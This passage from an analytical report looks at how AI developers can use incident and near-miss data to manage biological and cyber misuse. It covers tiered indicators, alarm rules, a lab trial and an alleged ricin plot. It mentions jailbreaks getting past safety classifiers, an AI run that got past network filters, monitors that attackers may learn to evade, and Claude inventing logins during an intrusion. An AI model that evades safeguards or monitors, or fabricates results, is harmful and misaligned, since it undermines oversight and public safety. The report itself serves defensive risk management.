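3. Reducing minor accidents also reduces major ones.

The first claim is the weakest. Heinrich's original data is no longer available, so nobody can check his figures, and a safety consultant quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* thought it "questionable" to call his work research at all. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that the triangular shape appears in most countries' accident statistics, but it would appear even if minor and major accidents had nothing in common, as in an office with 300 paper cuts and one fatal fire.

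The third claim depends on how far the second one holds. Suppose a company halves the causes of its minor accidents. Its major accidents should fall by about 45% if 90% of them have those same causes, but by only about 5% if 10% do. Minor accidents halve in both cases, so the company can't tell from counting them which case it is in. Texas City was probably closer to the second case, since its injury rate improved while its leaks increased.

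### What records from 27,000 mines show

In the largest test of the triangle, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They asked whether a mine that had more minor events in one year was more likely to have a death in the next.

| Event in the previous year | Odds of a fatal year, per extra event | The same, adjusted for hours worked and the other events |
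|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with days of lost or restricted work | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

All four kinds of event predicted deaths. Much of the effect came from exposure, because a mine that employs more people has more accidents of every kind. After adjustment for exposure, only disabling injuries and near misses predicted deaths. About three-quarters of the near misses were unplanned falls of roof or rock, which could easily have killed someone. This supports Hopkins's view that a company should count events that could lead to the disaster it fears.

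However, the adjusted figures don't account for the type of mine. Almost half the mines produced sand and gravel, usually from open pits with no roof to fall, so a record of roof falls may partly just identify the underground mines, which are more dangerous anyway.

The study found no fixed ratio. Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 near misses raise the risk of a death as much as one disabling injury. However, odds ratios multiply, so their figures give about 25 near misses before the adjustment and 16 after it. The triangle was also clearer when they grouped injuries by working days lost than when they used the regulator's categories.

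They conclude that reducing minor events should reduce deaths by an unknown proportion. That is plausible, but their data can't establish it. They only observed the mines, and good management may reduce both minor events and deaths. They also didn't test whether the minor events and the deaths had the same causes.

Studies that did examine causes have reached different conclusions. Yorio and Moore cite one that found separate causes for severe and less severe accidents, and another that found the same causes for both. They also describe safety writer Fred Manuele's argument that deaths often occur without earlier warning from lesser events. By contrast, *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) compared accidents and near misses in which Dutch trains had passed a red signal, and found the same pattern of causes in both.

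The Dutch result is unsurprising, because passing a red signal is the same error whether or not another train is in the way. The hypothesis is more doubtful when the minor and major events differ in kind. It is also easier to confirm when "cause" is defined more broadly. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, require only that "similar networks of influencing factors" may contribute to both minor and major events. Almost any two accidents at one company share some factor that broad, such as a tight budget.

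### From fraud to a biological attack

Fraud and biological attacks differ in most of the ways that matter for this inference.

| | Fraud and deepfakes | A biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who attempts it | Many people, mostly for money, influence or sexual images | Very few people, who want to kill many others |
| What the model supplies | Often the finished product, such as a message or a fake video | Advice that someone must then carry out |
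| Main obstacle | Deceiving the victim and collecting the money | Practical skill, materials, equipment and time |
| What the developer can see | Much of the offence | A request for help, and little of what follows |

The yearly number of AI-assisted biological attacks is roughly the product of three things:

attacks = people who try × share who get useful help from a model × share of those who succeed

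A count of scams contains almost no information about the first or the third. It might contain some about the second, because fraudsters and would-be terrorists have to get past some of the same safeguards.

This shared obstacle is the best argument for inferring one from the other. A jailbreak developed for writing scam messages may also work on biology questions. Fake accounts and resellers conceal every kind of customer, and a ban that fails to keep out a fraudster may also fail against someone more dangerous. If the share of malicious users who get useful help doubles and nothing else changes, the expected number of attacks doubles too. Evasion is common enough to count, so a developer could notice the change long before an attack.

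However, most changes in the number of scams have other causes, such as more users or a newly profitable trick. Scams and biological misuse also don't face all the same safeguards. Anthropic developed classifiers that screen both prompts and answers for content related to chemical and biological weapons, so a jailbreak that gets Claude to write a scam message may still fail to get a dangerous answer past them. Even a large increase in evasion matters little if almost nobody is trying to build a weapon, or if those who try fail in the laboratory.

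A developer shouldn't use the total amount of fraud as a biological indicator, because the case against it is stronger than the case for it. For evasion, the case in favor is stronger, provided the developer measures it on the safeguards that protect against biological misuse. Suppose an audit finds that 2% of serious biological requests got past the classifiers in one quarter and 6% in the next. The increase is a good reason to repair the classifiers, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is. A kick is a better precursor of a blowout than evasion is of a biological attack, because every blowout starts with a kick, while an attacker could build a biological weapon without using a model.

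### The alleged ricin plot

On 7 November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men, accusing them of planning a terrorist attack with ricin, a plant poison. Federal investigators took over the case in January 2026 and filed charges in May, according to Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* and the public broadcaster News On AIR (2026). No court had yet tested the allegations when International Business Times UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* reported the charges. The doctor's lawyer says that somebody lured his client into what seemed to be an ordinary business and never told him to extract ricin, and that police found none in his possession.

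In their stress test, Gomez and colleagues discarded the plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They also noted that the accused already knew some toxicology.

There is some public evidence about AI, but not much. Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), a private assessment based on press reports, states that the doctor followed detailed instructions from a handler abroad and also researched with search engines and ChatGPT. The Indian Express' *From invisible life to national probe* reports that officials cited his "AI searches" as one sign of his intent. None of this shows that ChatGPT gave him anything he couldn't have got from the handler or an ordinary search. Extremist groups also circulate their own manuals, according to Nanjappa's *India faces fresh terror threat as ISIS steps up bio-weapons propaganda* (2026).

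It is also unclear how close the plot came to causing harm. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* (2025) reports that, a few days after the arrests, investigators said the process was incomplete and they didn't know how the men meant to use the poison. The Indian Express reports that forensic tests later found traces of ricin, but that investigators believed the doctor had neither isolated it nor found an effective way to deliver it. There is no recorded case of ricin causing mass casualties, so even a successful attack might have fallen well short of a catastrophe.

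If the allegations are true, the police had a near miss. For OpenAI, the answer depends on what ChatGPT did.

| What happened | What the developer learns |
|---|---|
| The model or a filter refuses a request from someone who seems to want a weapon | Someone is trying, and the safeguard worked |
| The person gets help that the safeguards should have blocked, and does nothing with it | The safeguard failed |
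| The person gets such help and starts work, and police intervene | The safeguard failed, and something outside the developer's control prevented the harm |
| Police stop a plot to which the model contributed nothing | Very little about the model |

A developer should count the second and third rows as near misses. The first is worth recording separately, just as a refinery records when a relief valve opens correctly. The ricin plot could belong in the third row or the fourth, or in neither if ChatGPT gave only harmless general information. The police seized four phones and two laptops, and OpenAI may have kept the conversations, so someone could probably find out where it belongs.

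If the records had shown that ChatGPT gave real help with a weapon, the plot would have moved from the lowest of the stress test's three results to the highest.

"Not confirmed" should therefore be a separate result that requires the developer to search its records by a fixed date and tell the authorities what it finds. Searching for one suspect's conversations takes little effort, while discarding the case leaves the question unanswered. In India the police found the suspect first, and the developer may have held the missing evidence.

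### What three quiet years prove

With so few near misses to study, it is tempting to draw comfort from the absence of an attack. But the limit on what a count of zero can prove applies here too, with years as the exposure. Three quiet years exclude, at 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. For other steady rates, the chance of seeing no attack is:

chance of no attacks = e^(−rate × years)

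| True rate of attacks | Chance of three years without one |
|---|---|
| One a year | 5% |
| One every 3 years | 37% |
| One every 10 years | 74% |
| One every 100 years | 97% |

Nobody thought AI was causing a biological catastrophe every year, so this excludes only rates that nobody believed. Excluding a rate above one every ten years would take 30 years without a catastrophe, and excluding a rate above one every hundred years would take 300.

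Years without an attack are some evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose a developer thinks the true rate is equally likely to be one attack every 10 years or one every 100 years. After three years without an attack, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 43%, which is a small change when hundreds of thousands of lives might depend on the answer.

The calculation also assumes a steady rate, which is unrealistic when models improve every few months. Years when models could give little useful help are poor evidence about models that can give more. If only the latest year is relevant, the limit rises to about three attacks a year. Detection is less of a problem than it is for fraud, because people would notice a mass-casualty attack, though they might not discover that the attacker had used AI.

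### Safeguards before an incident

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for some of its models as a precaution, without waiting for an incident and while its test results were ambiguous. The rules for releasing a model at this level are meant mainly to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic reports that it could put the protections in place at reasonable cost, which makes the decision easier to defend. The company will have spent some money and blocked some legitimate questions unnecessarily if the models turn out to be less dangerous than feared. But if they are as dangerous as feared and the company had waited for an incident before acting, the first incident could have been the catastrophe.

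### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether models help beginners in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus, using a harmless substitute. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

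The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks.

| | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main result, but with only nine successes, this is limited evidence of safety. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. In absolute terms, the data are compatible with an increase of up to about 7 percentage points.

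The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

Other results suggest the models helped a little. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and it finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the trial, so it is less convincing than the main result.

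The intermediate steps are also useful because, like the precursors in Hopkins's zoom effect, they occur often enough to measure even when final success is rare. A developer that repeated the trial every year could see whether novices were getting further, even if hardly anyone finished. It would still have to show that progress on the early steps makes final success more likely.

Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to AI lost some confidence in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and heavier use didn't predict success at cell culture. This may be why models that do well on written biology tests, where an expert phrases the question, are less useful to a beginner who can't recognise a bad answer.

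The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, so completing the core tasks was much easier than making a weapon. But participants had only four hours a day, couldn't study at home and received little training in how to use the models. A determined group could spend more time and might include someone with experience. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

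The models have also changed. Two new models came out during the trial, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after it ended. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have reported results by October 2026. The 2025 trial therefore provides a baseline for later trials, but its results can't justify removing safeguards from a newer model.

For biological misuse, a developer has to rely on capability tests, laboratory trials and checks on its own safeguards, and investigate any credible near miss. Cyber misuse produces many more events that a developer can count, because attackers usually pass through several visible stages before they do serious damage.

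## A tiered indicator set for AI-enabled cyber misuse

Cyberattacks that involve AI are common enough for a developer to count them and decide in advance how to respond to each count. But a rising count could mean that the model has become more dangerous or that the safeguards have become weaker, so risk managers use separate indicators for the two.

### Pairing risk with control

A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as the share of test jailbreaks they stop. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes joining them in if-then pairs. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level, and the developer pauses development until it does.

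The match depends on a risk tolerance, the most risk that society will accept. Suppose the tolerance for some disaster is a 1% chance a year, and a model without safeguards would create a 5% chance. The safeguards must then remove at least 80% of the risk. If the next model would create a 20% chance without safeguards, they must remove at least 95%. Any two of the risk tolerance, the risk without safeguards, and the required reduction determine the third.

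Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, requires a particular level of security to keep the yearly risk of major economic damage below 1%. They suggest linking such scores to real-world risk by asking experts which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. They acknowledge that these links are hard to establish with current methods.

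Incident data can indicate either the level of risk or how well a safeguard works. Campos and colleagues list growing criminal use of language models as a risk indicator and the number of jailbroken interactions per month as a control indicator. The monthly count is a lagging indicator of the safeguard, while a jailbreak test before release is a leading one.

### How far developers do this

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. A score of 10% on a criterion means the framework barely mentions that practice.

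| Practice | Result |
|---|---|
| Risk thresholds with numbers | 8 of 12 companies scored 10% or less |
| Tracking changes in risk outside the company | 10 of 12 scored 10% or less |
| Thresholds with numbers for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |
| Justifying that each pair keeps risk within the tolerance | No company scored above 50% |
| Monitoring whether safeguards still work | The best score was 43% |

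The third row matters most for misuse. A company could promise, for instance, that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts will succeed, but none had made that kind of promise.

The scores cover companies' documents rather than their practice, so some companies may track these figures privately. The researchers assessed Anthropic's policy before its rewrite in February 2026. Campos helped write the standard and was also one of the assessors. Still, the difficulty of the standard alone doesn't explain the low scores, because a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54% overall, while the highest actual score was 34%.

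*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk standards and found a similar gap. The companies often didn't make clear how a test result related to the severity and likelihood of harm. In July 2026, a broader assessment by the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies and gave none above a C+, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

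OpenAI came close to using a pair in August 2026. When it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it required stricter controls, including isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the model's weights. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). But these requirements only listed protections to install, which doesn't show how often the protections fail.

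### An illustrative set

The set below adapts the four tiers of API RP 754, the refinery standard, to attacks in which people misuse a model. It is an illustration, and all its limits are invented. A developer would need a separate set for its own agents, because jailbreaks and sandbox escapes involve different safeguards.

| Tier | Who holds the data | Delay | Likely bias | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
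| **1. Severe harm with an AI contribution:** an attack that endangers life, stops an essential service or costs over $10 million | Victims, insurers and police; the developer has the session logs | Weeks to months | Misses attacks in which nobody recognises the model's part | After one event, restrict the abilities the attacker used within 24 hours, and restore them only after an outside review |
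| **2. Contained breaches:** an attacker uses the model to enter a system, with less harm than in Tier 1 | The developer, the victim and incident-response firms | Days to months | Favours noisy attacks and well-defended victims | After one event, ban the accounts, warn the victim and repeat the cyber tests within 30 days |
| **3. Challenges to safeguards:** a serious request for help with an attack gets past a filter, but no breach follows | The developer | Hours to weeks | Rises with use and with better detection | When the monthly count reaches the alarm limit, explain the rise within five working days or tighten the filters |
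| **4. Upkeep of safeguards:** under 99% of sessions monitored, flagged sessions waiting over three days, or a cyber evaluation over 30 days late | The developer | A day or less | Staff can improve the figures by rushing reviews | Give no new users access until the figure is back within its limit |

Tiers 1 and 2 require action after a single event because one developer will probably see too few events to estimate a rate. GTG-1002's espionage campaign would have counted as one Tier 2 event, no matter how many of its roughly 30 targets it broke into, unless the harm turned out to be severe. That event would have required Anthropic to repeat its cyber tests as well as ban the accounts.

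The risk indicator, the model's measured capability, determines how strict the limits are. RP 754 similarly sets a lower reporting threshold for a toxic gas than for gasoline. A developer might apply the limits in the table to a model that could carry out most of an attack by itself, but require three Tier 2 events before repeating the tests on a weaker model.

Tier 3 should be read alongside Tier 4, because a steady Tier 3 count is reassuring only if the review backlog is under control. Suppose monitors flag 400 sessions a month, staff review them all, and one in 20 turns out to be serious, giving a Tier 3 count of 20. If flags double to 800 and the same share is serious, but staff can still review only 400, the count stays at about 20 while serious events rise to 40.

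Some figures of this kind already exist. OpenAI reported in November that it monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, though a Tier 4 indicator would need the percentage. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI can halt a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is a useful control indicator, since engineers needed about two and a half hours to stop the run that got past OpenAI's network filters in September. But the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act.

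*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) warns that such delays can make an otherwise sound control ineffective. A program that sends one request a second can send 1,800 before a monitor with a 30-minute delay raises an alert.

They also used public documents to reconstruct how a typical developer makes decisions. They found someone with the authority to expand a model's deployment, but nobody named as having the authority to reduce it. Each action in the table therefore needs a named person who can order it without waiting for the people responsible for sales or release dates.

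### The alarm rule

The Tier 3 alarm compares each month's count with a baseline, here 20 events. In a Poisson model, events happen independently and at a steady average rate, and the standard deviation of the count is the square root of the expected number:

alarm limit = expected count + 3 × √(expected count)

If the expected count is 20 events a month, the limit is 20 + 3 × 4.47 = 33.4, so a count of 34 or more sets off the alarm. Chance alone would produce such a count in about 0.27% of months, or once in 31 years. If exposure doubles, the expected count is 40 and the limit is 40 + 3 × 6.32 = 58.97, so the alarm goes off at 59.

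The next table shows what happens if the developer leaves the limit at 34. At the start, 80 real events happen each month and the monitors catch a quarter of them.

| Change | Real events | Expected count | Chance of an alarm in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0.3% |
| Misuse per session rises by half | 120 | 30 | 26% |
| Misuse per session doubles | 160 | 40 | 85% |
| Use of the model doubles | 160 | 40 | 85% |
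| Monitors catch half of the events instead of a quarter | 80 | 40 | 85% |

In the last row, better monitoring alone will almost certainly set off the alarm within two months.

Raising the limit to 59 after a monitoring upgrade would prevent this, but only if the upgrade doubled the detection rate. If it did less, the higher limit could hide a real increase in misuse. A safer method is to run the old and new monitors on the same traffic for several months. The alarm stays at 34 for events the old monitor catches, while the new one collects data for its own baseline.

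OpenAI's expanded system for monitoring agents shows why this requires planning. According to Business Today, the system looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, uses other models to review the model's reasoning and actions, and can send investigative agents through the full transcript. Each added layer could raise the count, so the records need to show which layers would have caught each event. The comparison is also useful only for a limited time, because attackers may learn to evade the old monitor.

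A limit that rises with usage also needs a fixed limit, so that the actions in Tiers 1 and 2 don't depend on how many people use the model.

The rule is also slow to detect moderate increases. If misuse rises by half, three monthly checks have about a 59% chance of detecting it. A quarterly check, with an expected count of 60 and an alarm at 84, has about a 75% chance. A developer could run both, using the monthly check for sudden jumps and the quarterly one for slower growth.

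False alarms become much more common if events aren't independent. Suppose they come in campaigns of four, with five campaigns in an average month. The expected count is still 20, but the monthly count would reach 34 or more by chance in about 7% of months, or once every 15 months instead of once in 31 years. The developer should therefore count campaigns where it can identify them.

Several harmless changes can set off the alarm, so staff should first investigate. If they can't explain the rise within five working days, the developer should tighten its filters. Unresolved doubt then leads to more caution, as it does under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts.

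### Incidents as the only trigger

Some people would go further and require evidence of real harm before a developer adopts any burdensome safeguard. Blocking questions about software flaws hinders attackers, but it also hinders the people who fix those flaws, whether or not the danger is real. Test scores are a weak justification for such safeguards if nobody has shown that they predict attacks.

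Cohere, an AI company, has used part of this argument. It left nuclear, self-replication and other risks out of its framework because studies of whether they would lead to real harm were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" (quoted by Stelling and colleagues). The same doubt applies to any safeguard that depends on an unproven test, though Cohere was not discussing cyberattacks or proposing an incident trigger.

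Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million a year in lost business and blocked legitimate work, and prevents 80% of the losses from a certain kind of attack. It is worth having only if those losses would exceed $50 million a year without it. A developer can't use a hacking test to determine whether the losses would be $5 million or $500 million, but might be able to estimate them from records of actual attacks.

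Waiting for incidents can be reasonable for frequent crimes with limited damage. OpenAI already handles persuasion risks partly this way. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves them outside the framework's capability thresholds and relies instead on measures such as usage rules and investigations of misuse.

The argument fails for rare, severe attacks. By the same calculation, a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion attack is an expected loss of $100 million a year, twice the amount that would justify the safeguard. Yet there would be no such attack to record in 99 years out of 100. Making incidents the only trigger also gives a developer the greatest reason not to look for them.

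### Incidents as a backstop

Incident data can justify tightening the safeguards that capability tests call for, but not relaxing them, because a takedown is much stronger evidence of misuse than a lack of takedowns is of no misuse.

The main advantage of a backstop is that it can work with poor data. If the developer misses an incident or finds it months late, the backstop doesn't act in time, but the safeguards are still at least as strong as the tests alone would have required. If the developer could relax safeguards after periods with no known incidents, every missed incident would count in favor of removing protection.

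Incidents can also reveal failures that capability scores don't measure. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now considers it the responsible approach to train frontier models without live internet access. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI kept many cyber research workloads paused until they met a tougher standard. The breach contributed to these stricter safeguards, but OpenAI said it wasn't the only reason for them.

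A backstop's mistakes accumulate. With a false alarm every 15 months, a developer could tighten its filters unnecessarily four times in five years. Each added safeguard should therefore have a review date. The developer could remove a safeguard if controlled tests showed that the others stopped everything it did, but not merely because no incidents had occurred.

A one-way rule also offers no protection if the company can rewrite it. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on earlier safety commitments. If a company published the rule and the reason for every change, outsiders could at least see when it had weakened the rule.

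### Incidents as a check on capability tests

Incident data can also show whether the tests are any good. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that capability tests show what a model can do, not how much risk it poses. It also notes that IEC 31010, an international standard for risk assessment, emphasises comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones.

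To do this, a developer would write down a forecast before release. Suppose it predicts 10 Tier 2 breaches in the first six months, based on its test results, safeguards and expected number of users.

| Breaches recorded | Chance if the forecast was right | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 22 or more | Under 0.1% | The tests understated the danger, the safeguards failed, or use grew faster than expected |
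| 2 or fewer | 0.3% | The tests overstated the danger, the safeguards worked better than expected, attackers chose another model, or the developer missed breaches |

The developer should act sooner on a high count than on a low one, because missed breaches can lower the count but not raise it. Before taking a low count as a reason to trust the model more, the developer should rule out poor detection.

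It is hard to tell whether test scores predict breach rates by comparing several models. If three models have different test scores and different breach rates, the two rankings will match by luck one time in six. With five models, the chance falls to one in 120, but newer models tend to score higher while attackers gain experience, so the rankings could match even if the tests predicted nothing. Developers also give their most capable models the strongest safeguards, which can lower those models' breach rates and make a good test look useless.

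A single well-documented attack avoids some of these problems because it can test a specific prediction. If a model reliably finds working logins in an evaluation but makes up logins in a real intrusion, as Claude sometimes did for GTG-1002, the evaluation probably leaves out something that matters in practice.

This use of incident data also gives a developer less reason to avoid looking for breaches, because an unexpected breach leads first to a better test, which is far less disruptive than a pause. But a six-month comparison may finish after the next model is on sale, so it can't replace a backstop. A developer can use the same Tier 2 records for both the comparison and the backstop, acting on each breach upon discovery and comparing the total with its forecast every six months.
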